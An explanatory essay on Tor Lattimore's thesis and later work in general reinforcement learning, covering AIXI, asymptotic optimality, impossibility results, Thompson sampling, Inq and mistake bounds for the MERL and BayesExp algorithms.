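# Tor Lattimore's "Theory of General Reinforcement Learning" and the limits of universal agents

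## The thesis and the problem it studies

Tor Lattimore wrote *Theory of general reinforcement learning* as his PhD thesis at the Australian National University. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. An agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and has to find out which behaviour earns the most reward over time. Most work in the field fixes a small family of problems and looks for an efficient algorithm. Lattimore instead studied how well an agent can possibly learn when it might face almost any problem a computer could simulate.

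Lattimore says in his profile, *Tor Lattimore*, that his supervisor was Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal general agent. The university's repository entry for the thesis has no date, and citations give either 2013 or 2014. Jan Leike gives 2013 in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a later thesis from Hutter's group. Leike thanks Lattimore there for many discussions and cites his thesis theorem by theorem, so 2013 is probably the safer year. Lattimore may have received the degree in 2014.

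In the abstract, Lattimore separates the computing time that learning requires from the data it requires, meaning how much experience an agent needs before it acts well. Lattimore sets computing time aside entirely, "sometimes even constructing agents that provably cannot be computed". This makes some famous problems trivial. With unlimited computing power, an agent that knows the rules of chess can play perfectly by searching the whole game tree. But an agent in an unknown environment has to discover the rules by acting. Lattimore mainly asks how fast an agent can learn, and how large the set of possible environments can be before learning becomes impossible. Other questions are how to measure intelligence and what the agent's loss function ought to be. In some extreme cases no agent can learn, though some form of learning is usually possible if the set of environments is not too large.

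Leike's citations show some of what the thesis contains. Chapter 2 includes a table of discount functions, chapter 3 a theorem on how much an agent can expect to learn about its environment, and chapter 5 results on acting optimally in the long run, along with a new agent called BayesExp. Lattimore later worked for many years on bandits (the simplest reinforcement learning problems, such as choosing between slot machines), published two books on them, and now works at DeepMind on SynthID, a system for marking AI-generated content.

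### The agent and its environment

At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward for every possible history and next action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible future.

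The thesis allows what happens next in an environment to depend on everything that has happened so far. In the standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, it depends only on the current state and action. The theory usually also assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get back to any state it has left. The agent can then try everything, several times if necessary, and no mistake is permanent.

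Leike gives two everyday reasons for dropping these assumptions. A supermarket shopper has to remember what is missing at home, because the current observation, the shelves, does not show it. And a robot that drives off a cliff cannot try again, whereas a program that loses an Atari game can start over. In *Roger the robot*, a website with demonstrations of general agents, Aslanides uses the word "trap" for situations like the cliff and treats traps as central to the field's negative results.

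Traps undermine the usual guarantees. One well-known bound, which Leike quotes, limits how much reward a learning algorithm loses compared with the best policy. The bound grows in proportion to the environment's diameter, the average number of steps a policy needs to get from one state to any other. A single trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Computability replaces these assumptions. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue from a strong form of the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a computer could in principle simulate the universe, perhaps with the help of random noise. If that is right, the class of all computable environments contains every situation an agent could meet. They restrict their proofs to deterministic environments for simplicity.

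The thesis keeps one assumption, that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike points out that this fits a chess program but not a real machine, which is part of the world it acts on.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

An agent that runs for ever could collect an infinite sum of rewards, and then it would have no way to compare two policies that both do so. A discount function solves this by attaching a weight γₜ to the reward at each time step t, with weights that add up to a finite total. Write Γₜ for the total weight from step t onwards. The value of a policy at step t is then the expected value of

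(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …) / Γₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t. Dividing by Γₜ keeps every value between 0 and 1, so a value late in the agent's life is comparable with an early one. The weight on a given step's reward never changes as time passes, and because of this the agent has no reason to abandon a plan merely because it has got halfway through it.

The effective horizon is the number of steps the agent must look ahead before only a negligible share of the weight remains. Under geometric discounting, the usual choice, each step's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous step's. If that fraction is 0.99 and "negligible" means 1%, the effective horizon is 459 steps, because 459 is the smallest power of 0.99 that gives a value below 0.01. The horizon stays the same length however long the agent has been running.

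With other discount functions, the horizon can grow over time. If γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), the remaining weight Γₜ is 1/t and the 1% horizon is 99t, so an agent looks 990 steps ahead at step 10 and 99,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. Lattimore and Hutter allow such functions partly because people also tend to become less short-sighted with age. They also have a mathematical reason, which is that whether an agent can learn to act optimally depends on how its horizon grows.

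### What would count as a solution?

If the agent knew its environment, the best policy would be the one with the highest value there. But the agent does not know its environment, and no single policy is best in every environment. For example, two environments might each offer the actions "left" and "right". In the first, starting with "left" brings reward 1 for ever and starting with "right" brings 0 for ever. In the second, the rewards are reversed. Any policy that does well in the first does badly in the second, and by the time the agent finds out which one it is in, its first action has already fixed all its later rewards.

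So the theory needs a standard that an agent could meet. One option is to average performance over environments, which leads to Bayes-optimality. Another is to require good behaviour only in the long run (asymptotic optimality, in a strong and a weak form). A third is to limit the number of time steps on which the agent falls well short of optimal behaviour. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) applied this standard to general environments in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*.

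### Prediction

The Bayesian standard grew out of the theory of prediction, which takes up the other half of Lattimore's thesis. In prediction, the learner watches a sequence and guesses what comes next. Its guesses don't affect the sequence, and it sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed considering every program that could produce the data and giving shorter programs more weight. This works well. Leike notes that if the sequence is deterministic and computable, the method makes no more wrong predictions than there are bits in the shortest program that generates it. According to its abstract, Lattimore's thesis gives both long-run results and finite error bounds for predictors in very general settings, including data whose behaviour drifts over time. dblp's *Tor Lattimore*, a bibliography page, lists three papers from those years on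 the subject: *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (2013) and *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013). An agent's problem is harder than a predictor's because what an agent sees depends on what it does.

### Bayes-optimality and AIXI

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives every environment in its environment class a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. After each observation, it raises the weight of environments that made the observation likely and lowers the weight of the rest. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected value under these weights.

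AIXI is the most ambitious case, and no computer can run it exactly. Its class contains all computable environments (and, strictly, slightly more). AIXI gives each environment an initial weight proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits shorter than another's therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight. The preference for simplicity comes from Ockham, and the principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the data goes back to Epicurus.

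Hutter gave several arguments that AIXI is the right ideal. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. It is also "balanced" Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does better on average across all environments, weighted by the prior. Hutter also proved the self-optimizing theorem. Roughly, if a class of environments allows policies whose value approaches the best achievable in every one of them, along the histories that the Bayesian agent generates, then the Bayesian agent's value approaches it too. He used this to show that Bayes-optimal agents eventually act optimally in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, given a growing effective horizon.

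Leike shows that the first argument is empty, because every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival policy dominates yours. At some history, your policy must be more likely than the rival to take some action. Consider an environment that replays that history, then gives reward 1 forever after this action and 0 forever after any other. This environment is computable, so it belongs to the class, and your policy gets more expected reward in it than the rival does, which contradicts the assumption that the rival dominates.

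Balanced Pareto optimality is equivalent to Bayes-optimality, so it is only as convincing as the prior. A badly chosen prior can make AIXI behave terribly.

The condition about histories matters for the remaining result, the self-optimizing theorem. Leike calls the theorem a source of "great confusion" because Hutter did not state clearly which policy generates the history. The theorem does not show that AIXI learns to act well in every computable environment. Hutter conjectured a version of that claim, namely that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall from the best achievable value, averaged over time, converges to zero.

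### Why AIXI stops exploring

Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, he showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. They found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

The problem arises because a Bayesian agent may not learn the value of policies it does not follow. As long as its prior gives the true environment some weight, its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but the theorem that guarantees this does not cover other policies.

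Suppose an agent can press "up", which always gives reward ½, or "down", which it has never tried. Its prior assigns 90% to the hypothesis that "down" leads to reward 0 for ever and 10% to the hypothesis that it leads to reward 1 for ever. The expected reward per step after pressing "down" is 0.1, so the agent presses "up". Both hypotheses predict the same result for "up", so after a million presses the odds are still nine to one. The agent predicts the value of its own policy perfectly, but if the second hypothesis is true, it gets only half of the achievable reward for ever.

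The outcome changes if the agent can undo the choice. Suppose a bad "down" loses the agent only a single step, after which "up" gives a reward of ½ again. With a discount of 0.99, trying "down" once has an expected value of about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for staying put, so the agent tries it. Bayesian agents therefore do explore, but only when the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss.

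Orseau's result shows that a general environment can always make an agent lose too much reward by exploring, even without a trap. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment where one action gives a reward of ½ at every step. The other action starts a detour that gives no reward and then returns the agent to where it began. The later the agent starts the detour, the longer it lasts. A detour started at step t continues until at most 1/t of the discounted weight remains. With geometric discounting at 0.99, a detour that begins at step 100 takes 459 steps, and one that begins at step 10,000 takes 917.

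Suppose the agent kept taking detours for ever. At the start of each one, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which shrinks towards zero, and the agent's estimate has to converge to this true value. But this environment is deterministic and is consistent with every observation so far, so its weight never drops below its prior weight, say 1/1,000. The agent could always stay put and earn ½ there, so it must estimate that its best plan is worth at least 1/2,000, whatever rewards the other environments give. The estimate therefore cannot approach zero, so the detours must eventually stop for good.

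Suppose a second environment is identical to the first up to that point, but taking the neglected action gives a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. The agent never takes that action, so it sees the same history and behaves the same way. From then on its value is ½ when the best achievable is 1. This shortfall of ½ persists at every later step, and averaging over time does not remove it.

Orseau named this the "good enough effect". It is consistent with Bayes-optimality because AIXI still has the highest expected value under its own prior, and the environments where it fails this way may have very little weight in that prior. Whether the failure matters depends on whether one thinks an agent should eventually do well in every environment it considers possible, or only on average over them. The averaging view is awkward because the agent's initial beliefs can keep it from ever learning some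 things.

On Leike's reading of the self-optimizing theorem, a Bayesian agent learns enough to act optimally if it is given a history from another policy that explores enough. This suggests repairing the agent by adding a reason to keep exploring when its prior no longer provides one.

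## Acting optimally in the limit

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, it ends up acting as well as an agent that knows the environment. A Bayes-optimal agent can fail this standard because it may stop exploring too early. Lattimore and Hutter defined a strong and a weak version of the standard in 2011 and asked whether any agent can meet them.

### The two definitions

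Let Vₜ be the value of the agent's policy from step t onwards, and let V*ₜ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 as t → ∞

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

((V*₁ − V₁) + (V*₂ − V₂) + … + (V*ₙ − Vₙ)) / n → 0 as n → ∞

If chance plays a part, the convergence has to happen with probability 1.

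A strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually makes only negligible mistakes, while a weakly asymptotically optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1, another always pays 0, and an agent plays the bad machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, and its average shortfall goes to zero, so it is weakly asymptotically optimal. But with a discount of 0.99, every mistake lowers its value by 0.01 at the step where it happens, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

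Both definitions start from the history that the agent has actually produced, so an agent that walks into a trap counts as optimal once it is there. They also ignore any finite period.

Lattimore and Hutter admit that the weak definition looks somewhat arbitrary. They could, for instance, have required the number of serious errors to grow more slowly than log n. They chose the weakest requirement of this kind that still made sense to them, and even that was too strong for some discount functions.

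### Three impossibility results

In the 2011 paper, all policies are deterministic, and the environment class contains all deterministic computable environments. The paper's first result is that no policy is strongly optimal in this class if the discount function is computable.

To see why, take an environment where "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" always gives 0, with a discount of 0.99. The best policy is to play "up" forever, which has a value of ½. Suppose the agent sometimes plays "down" 29 times in a row, the smallest number of steps that carries more than a quarter of the discounted weight. At the start of such a run, only 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.747 of the weight lies beyond it, so the agent's value is at most 0.374. A strongly optimal agent's value has to converge to ½ here, so after some step T it never plays "down" 29 times in a row again.

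A second environment is identical up to step T. After T, "down" gives 0 until the agent has played it 29 times in a row, when it starts giving 1. The agent never reaches the 29th "down", so it sees the same rewards in both environments and acts the same way in both. Its value is at most ½. A policy that always plays "down" gets 0 for 28 steps and 1 at every step after that, for a value of 0.99²⁸ ≈ 0.755. The agent's value therefore stays more than 0.25 below optimal forever. The second environment is computable because a program can contain the number T, even if nobody knows how to work it out.

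So a deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in the first environment only if it eventually stops making long explorations, and then it can't notice if they become worthwhile.

Second, no computable policy is even weakly optimal. Consider an environment that runs the agent's policy, gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy picks, and gives 1 for any other action. If the policy is computable, so is this environment. The agent gets 0 at every step when it could have had 1, so its average shortfall is exactly 1.

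Lattimore and Hutter think this is less bad than it sounds, because the environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and the world is not usually built to defeat one particular agent. But they worry about environments that contain another learning agent, because the two could race without limit to become more complex than each other.

Computable policies that choose actions at random also fail to be asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) note in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a simple change extends the argument to stochastic policies. For example, the environment can give a reward of 1 for whichever of two actions the policy is less likely to take. The agent's expected reward is then at most about ½ per step, so its average shortfall stays near ½ or above, which rules out weak optimality as well. Lattimore and Hutter had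 left open whether a stochastic computable policy could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely.

The third result concerns far-sighted agents. With discount weights 1/(t(t+1)), half of the weight remaining at step t lies beyond step 2t. To learn whether a plan with long-delayed rewards is worthwhile, the agent may have to explore from step t to step 2t, doubling the time it has been running.

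Suppose "up" gives ½ and "down" gives ¼, and the agent plays "down" from t to 2t infinitely often. During the first half of each such stretch, its value is at most 7/16, which is 1/16 below the best. Those steps make up a quarter of all steps up to 2t, so its average shortfall by then is at least 1/64. Because this happens infinitely often, the average does not converge to zero. A weakly optimal agent must therefore eventually stop playing these full stretches of "down". But in another environment, which looks the same to the agent from then on, "down" gives 1 after a full stretch. Always playing "down" is then worth about ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = 5/8, while the agent gets at most ½. Its shortfall stays at about 1/8 or more, so the average does not converge to zero here either.

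This proof also covers incomputable policies. Leike quotes a more general version from Lattimore's thesis, in which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments unless the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

### Exploring in bursts

Under geometric discounting, the effective horizon has a constant length, so an agent can explore for a whole horizon at a time without spending a fixed fraction of its time exploring. Lattimore and Hutter used this to construct a policy that is weakly optimal, with probability 1, in all deterministic computable environments. The policy uses random numbers, although they say a suitable fixed sequence could replace them.

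The agent keeps a list of all the environments in the class. At each step, it finds the first one that fits everything it has seen and takes the best action for that environment. At step t, it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/t. A burst lasts for log t steps, during which the agent chooses its actions uniformly at random.

The proof first shows that the agent's model eventually stops changing, because the agent only moves down the list and can never move past the true environment, which always fits the data. The final model may still be wrong about actions that the agent has not tried.

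Suppose the model is wrong enough that its best policy does worse than the optimal one by some fixed amount on average. Then the steps at which the agent could gain a lot by acting differently make up a fraction of all steps that does not tend to zero. Exploration bursts start at infinitely many of these steps, because the probabilities 1/t, summed over them, add up to infinity. At each such step, playing the optimal actions for some fixed number of steps h would produce an observation that the model rules out. Once log t is larger than h, every burst has a fixed chance of choosing those actions at random. Since there are infinitely many such bursts, one eventually does, and the agent has to drop the model. This contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled on it.

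The cost of exploring is small. With natural logarithms, the agent spends only about 100 of its first million steps on bursts.

Exploring one step at a time would not be enough. In the example with the hidden reward after 29 "downs", an agent that explored with probability 1/t at each step t would need 29 exploratory steps in a row. The chance that this ever happens from step 100 onwards is below 10⁻⁵⁷. The bursts also have to keep getting longer, because another environment could require 30 "downs", or 3,000.

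The theorem guarantees only that the agent eventually succeeds, which could take extremely long even with bursts. If "down" is worthless under the agent's first consistent model, coin flips have to produce 29 "downs" in a row. Bursts are rare, so the number of steps needed has roughly 20,000 digits.

The positive result also depends on how the theory keeps total reward finite. Lattimore and Hutter expected it to extend to horizons that grow no faster than log t. But it fails if we drop discounting and instead consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, though all the negative results still hold there.

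### Thompson sampling

The burst policy works only in deterministic environments. Lattimore's BayesExp also works in stochastic ones and is weakly optimal if the horizon grows more slowly than time. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) removed the condition on the horizon by using a randomised policy and a different kind of convergence.

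Thompson sampling was introduced in 1933 as a method for bandits. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The Bayes-optimal agent that gave "down" a 10% chance of being the better button never pressed it. With Thompson sampling, it would draw that hypothesis one time in ten, so it would eventually press "down" and find out whether it was better.

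Leike and colleagues proved that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling converges to zero in every environment of any countable class, whatever the discount function. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean.

The proof relies on an agent learning to predict the results of its own policy. Here, that policy includes a lasting chance of following the best policy for any environment that keeps some weight in the agent's beliefs, so the agent also learns to predict the results of those policies. In the long run, the drawn environment's best policy and the truly optimal policy are each very likely to have nearly the same value, over the next horizon, in the drawn environment as in the true one. The drawn environment's best policy is at least as good there as the truly optimal one, so it must be nearly as good in the true environment too.

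Neither convergence in mean nor weak optimality implies the other. Convergence in mean allows serious mistakes if their probability goes to zero, while weak optimality allows them if the fraction of time spent making them does. The far-sighted agent can converge in mean without being weakly optimal. Suppose that each time its age reaches a power of two, 2ⁿ, it decides with probability 1/n to explore until its age has doubled. The probability that it is exploring goes to zero, and so does its expected shortfall. But it explores infinitely often, and each time its average shortfall rises to at least 1/64 again. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues explicitly left that question open.

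Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to a plan for a whole horizon. If it has just started a run of 29 "downs" in the environment where "down" is worthless, the best action is to turn back at once, but the agent carries on. Leike and colleagues give an example in which this happens infinitely often with probability 1.

Thompson sampling can also lose far more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.999, exactly one of 1,000 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With a discount of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and loses a total of 1 over 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines on average before it finds the best one, and loses at least 1 on each failure.

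In a later summary, *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues mention another weakness of Thompson sampling. Sometimes the most efficient way to learn is to take an informative action that is certainly not the best one. Thompson sampling rarely does this, because it only tries actions that might be optimal.

### Inq and strong optimality

No one knew whether a stochastic policy could be strongly optimal until Cohen and colleagues introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq explores to learn about its environment, and it measures what it learns by information gain, which is how much its beliefs change after new observations.

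At every step, Inq considers an "expedition" of each length m, which is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. It also considers expeditions that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago and could now continue. It takes the next action of each of these plans with probability proportional to the plan's expected information gain, capped at 1/(m²(m+1)). The caps add up to 1 over all lengths and starting points. Otherwise, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

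Inq's prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain about which environment is the true one. As Inq learns, the expected information gain of every expedition goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. When even the most informative m-step plan would yield almost no information, Inq already predicts the results of every m-step plan almost correctly. Its Bayes-optimal action is then nearly optimal in the true environment, and Inq almost always takes it. The shortfall therefore converges to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, including stochastic ones.

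The theorem requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for any share of the weight, however small, there is a fixed number of steps, the same at every age of the agent, beyond which no more than that share remains. Geometric discounting meets this condition. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal, but they did not prove it.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of 2011, because that proof needs a step T after which the agent never completes another run of 29 "downs". A stochastic agent can avoid having such a step. Suppose it plays "down" at step t with probability t^(−1/29), and makes a new random choice at every step. The chance that 29 "downs" in a row start around step t is then about 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so the agent completes infinitely many runs. Yet the chance of a "down" at any single step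 goes to zero, so the agent's value still converges to ½ if "down" is worthless. Even in the middle of a run, it will probably turn back at the next step. (The decline is very slow: the chance is still 62% at step one million and falls to 10% only at step 10²⁹.)

Inq similarly has to choose at each step whether to continue an expedition, so it completes a long one only by making the same unlikely choice many times. A fixed schedule like t^(−1/29) would not work in an environment that offers chances to learn so rarely that the exploration probabilities at those moments have a finite sum. Inq avoids this by basing exploration on how much there is to learn instead of on the time step.

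Cohen and colleagues also tested a simplified version of Inq in small grid worlds with one source of reward. On a 10 × 10 grid, it roughly matched Thompson sampling and BayesExp. On a 20 × 20 grid, it again matched BayesExp but beat Thompson sampling. They think the Thompson agent did worse because it often sampled an environment where the reward was too far away to reach within its six-step planning horizon, and then moved at random. The experiment is weak evidence about general environments, since exploring a grid well just means visiting new squares.

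*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, an agent that needs no model of its environment. It directly predicts how much discounted reward will follow each action, then usually takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes acts at random. Because the random actions never stop, its shortfall need not go to zero. But with suitable settings, the shortfall eventually stays at or below any chosen tolerance ε, with probability 1. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the theorem allows at most one random decision in 10,000. By comparison, the 2011 proof shows that no deterministic policy can guarantee any tolerance below ¼.

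AIQI's guarantee relies on a "grain of truth" assumption. At least one of the hypotheses it considers must correctly describe the rewards that follow from its own policy, which in turn depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI can fail when it learns from a history that another policy produced, because it then learns how good actions are under that policy instead of its own.

| Policy | Environments | Discounting | Guarantee |
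|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts (Lattimore and Hutter) | deterministic, computable | geometric | average shortfall goes to 0 with probability 1 |
| Thompson sampling (Leike and colleagues) | any countable class | any | expected shortfall goes to 0 |
| Inq (Cohen and colleagues) | all computable, including stochastic | bounded horizon | shortfall goes to 0 with probability 1 |
| AIQI (Kim and Lee) | any class with a grain of truth | geometric or faster decay | shortfall ends up at most ε with probability 1 |

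### Computability

No computable policy is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The burst policy is not computable because it has to find the first computable environment that fits its history, and no program can list exactly the computable environments. This difficulty disappears for smaller classes. Lattimore and Hutter note that a computer with a source of random numbers could run their policy for finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

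For the full class, the next best option is a limit-computable policy, which a program can approximate ever more closely without being able to determine how close it has come. Leike showed that AIXI is not limit-computable, although policies that come within any fixed ε of its expected value are. He then built a limit-computable version of BayesExp that is weakly optimal in all computable stochastic environments. It requires a computable sequence of tolerances εₜ that shrinks to zero slowly enough for Hₜ(εₜ)/(tεₜ) to go to zero. Here Hₜ(εₜ) is the effective horizon at step t if a share εₜ counts as negligible. The sequence εₜ = 1/√t works under geometric discounting, but no sequence works with the weights 1/(t(t+1)).

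The argument against computable policies does not apply to limit-computable ones. The environment would need the policy's final answer before giving a reward, and no program can reliably determine whether it has that answer.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extended this to environments that contain other learning agents. They use a reflective oracle, a limit-computable device that lets programs query the behaviour of programs that use the same device, including themselves. They use it to construct a class of policies that includes all computable policies and Thompson sampling over the environments that the policies in the class can create. Each agent can therefore treat the others as part of an environment that it already considers possible. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, they converge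 to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know the rules at the start. No agent could then gain more than a small amount by changing its policy alone, and the race that Lattimore and Hutter feared does not arise, at least for these agents.

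## Bounding the number of mistakes

An asymptotically optimal agent may act badly for longer than anyone will run it. A designer would rather have a bound on the number of mistakes the agent will make, whichever environment it is in. Lattimore and colleagues proved such bounds in 2013 for an agent that starts with a list of candidate environments, or models, one of which is the true one. The list has to be finite, but each model can be random, depend on the whole past and contain traps.

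### Sample complexity

The work on these bounds uses geometric discounting and does not divide values by the remaining weight, so values run from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10.

Choose an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The agent makes a mistake at step t if V*ₜ − Vₜ > ε. Let L be the number of mistakes over its whole infinite life. The policy's sample complexity is the smallest number Λ for which

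P(L > Λ) < δ in every environment of the class.

A strongly asymptotically optimal agent also makes only finitely many mistakes at any given accuracy, but there may be no upper limit on that number across environments. Here, a single bound Λ must hold for every environment in the class.

A mistake in this sense depends on the agent's policy from step t onwards, so an agent that takes a good action now but is about to take a bad one is already making a mistake.

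### How MERL works

The algorithm of 2013 is called MERL, for Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning. It looks d steps ahead, where d = ln(8/((1 − γ)ε))/(1 − γ). Rewards beyond that point add at most ε/8 to any value. MERL then repeats the following steps:

1. For each remaining model, it works out the policy that would be optimal if that model were true. Among these policies, it finds the one on which two remaining models disagree most about the reward over the next d steps.
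2. If they disagree by more than ε/4, it follows that policy for d steps. Otherwise it takes one action from the optimal policy of the first model left on its list.
3. After an exploration phase, it compares the return (the discounted reward it actually received) with the two predictions. For the model with the higher prediction, the error is the prediction minus the return. For the other model, it is the return minus the prediction. MERL multiplies each error by 1 − γ and adds it to that model's running total.
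4. It drops a model whose total after n tests has reached √(2n ln(n/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ.

(MERL also keeps separate totals for disagreements of different sizes, and it checks them only after certain numbers of tests.)

As long as the true environment is on the list, its prediction lies between the two extremes, so at least one of the two models is off by more than ε/8 on average, and neither has a negative average error. The true model's average error is zero, so its total drifts up and down like a gambler's winnings in a fair game and is unlikely ever to reach the threshold. If a model is wrong in every test, its total grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds the threshold, which grows only slightly faster than √n.

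When the remaining models agree to within ε/4, the agent can follow the optimal policy of any of them and do at most 5ε/8 worse than the best policy in the true environment.

Algorithms for Markov decision processes usually test a model's transition frequencies by counting how often each action leads from one state to another. This is impossible in a general environment because the agent never sees the same history twice, so it would have only one observation from which to estimate each frequency. But every model predicts a return for every phase, so MERL can add up the errors in a model's predicted returns across situations that have nothing else in common.

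The hardest part of the proof concerns steps at which MERL is not exploring. Even if it is following a nearly optimal policy, its current value is lower when it is likely to start exploring within the next d steps. Lattimore and colleagues show that this cannot happen too often, because if MERL were often likely to explore, it would often do so, and the number of exploration phases is limited.

### Upper and lower bounds

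With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes that MERL makes is at most of the order of

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) × log²(N/(δε(1 − γ)))

where N is the number of models and smaller logarithmic factors are left out. The main terms have a simple explanation. There are N models to test. It takes about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) tests to detect an error of ε in returns that can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), and each test lasts roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The number of possible observations does not appear, and neither does the length of the environment's memory.

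No algorithm can do much better on every class. Lattimore and colleagues show this with N environments that share four states and N actions and differ only in which action is best in one of the states. In the kth environment, the kth action has better odds than the rest by a margin of ε(1 − γ). With an accuracy of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the margin is 0.01, so the agent's task resembles finding the one coin among N that lands heads 51% of the time when the others are fair. The agent learns almost nothing about the other actions by trying one. Known results on bandits then imply that every algorithm's sample complexity is at least of order N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(1/δ), which matches the upper bound except for logarithms.

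### Infinite classes

Some infinite classes also have a bound. Here the distance between two environments is the largest difference in value between them, over all policies and histories. If a class is compact under this distance, finitely many balls of radius ε cover it. MERL can then test balls instead of single environments. The bound stays the same, with N now the number of balls, but a step counts as a mistake only if the shortfall exceeds 2ε.

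For example, suppose one slot machine always pays ½ and another pays 1 with an unknown probability p. There are infinitely many possible values of p, but with a discount of 0.9, two environments whose values of p differ by 0.01 are only 0.1 apart, so 50 balls of radius 0.1 cover the class.

The class of all computable environments is not compact, and no agent has a finite bound on its mistakes across the whole class. Lattimore and colleagues cite the impossibility results of 2011 for this, but a guessing game also shows it. At each step, one of two actions pays 1 and the other pays 0, according to a fixed list of n bits followed by zeros forever. Every such environment is computable, and none contains a trap. If the n bits came from coin flips, no policy could guess more than half of them correctly on average. So for any policy, there is some list on which it makes a number of mistakes roughly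 proportional to n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, no single Λ covers all the lists. The class is not compact because two different lists are always at a distance of at least 1, and a finite number of small balls cannot cover infinitely many of them.

### BayesExp

MERL discards a lot of information. It tests only two models in each phase and compares them using only rewards, so even an observation that would immediately decide between them has no effect. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) replaced MERL with a version of BayesExp that uses observations as well as rewards and updates all the models together.

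This version gives every model the same initial weight and combines their predictions into a weighted mixture, as a Bayesian agent does. It then considers the optimal policy of each remaining model and the Bayes-optimal policy. For each policy, it measures the distance between each model's predictions for the next d steps and the mixture's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the largest distance is more than ε(1 − γ)/4, BayesExp follows the corresponding policy for d steps. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action.

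In the two-button example, one model predicts a reward of 1 forever after "down" and the other predicts 0. With equal weights, each model is a distance of ½ from the mixture, so BayesExp presses "down", even though it might lose all future reward by doing so.

To decide which models to drop, BayesExp keeps a running total for each model of its squared distances from the mixture, under the policies that the agent actually follows. It drops the model when the total exceeds ln(4N/δ²). A Bayesian mixture learns to predict so quickly that the true model's total stays below this limit for ever with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Every exploration phase adds at least (ε(1 − γ)/4)² to the total of some remaining model. Since there are N models and each has a limited total, the number of exploration phases is at most

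16N / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln(4N/δ²)

The resulting bound on mistakes is of the order of N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(1/(ε(1 − γ))) × log(N/δ).

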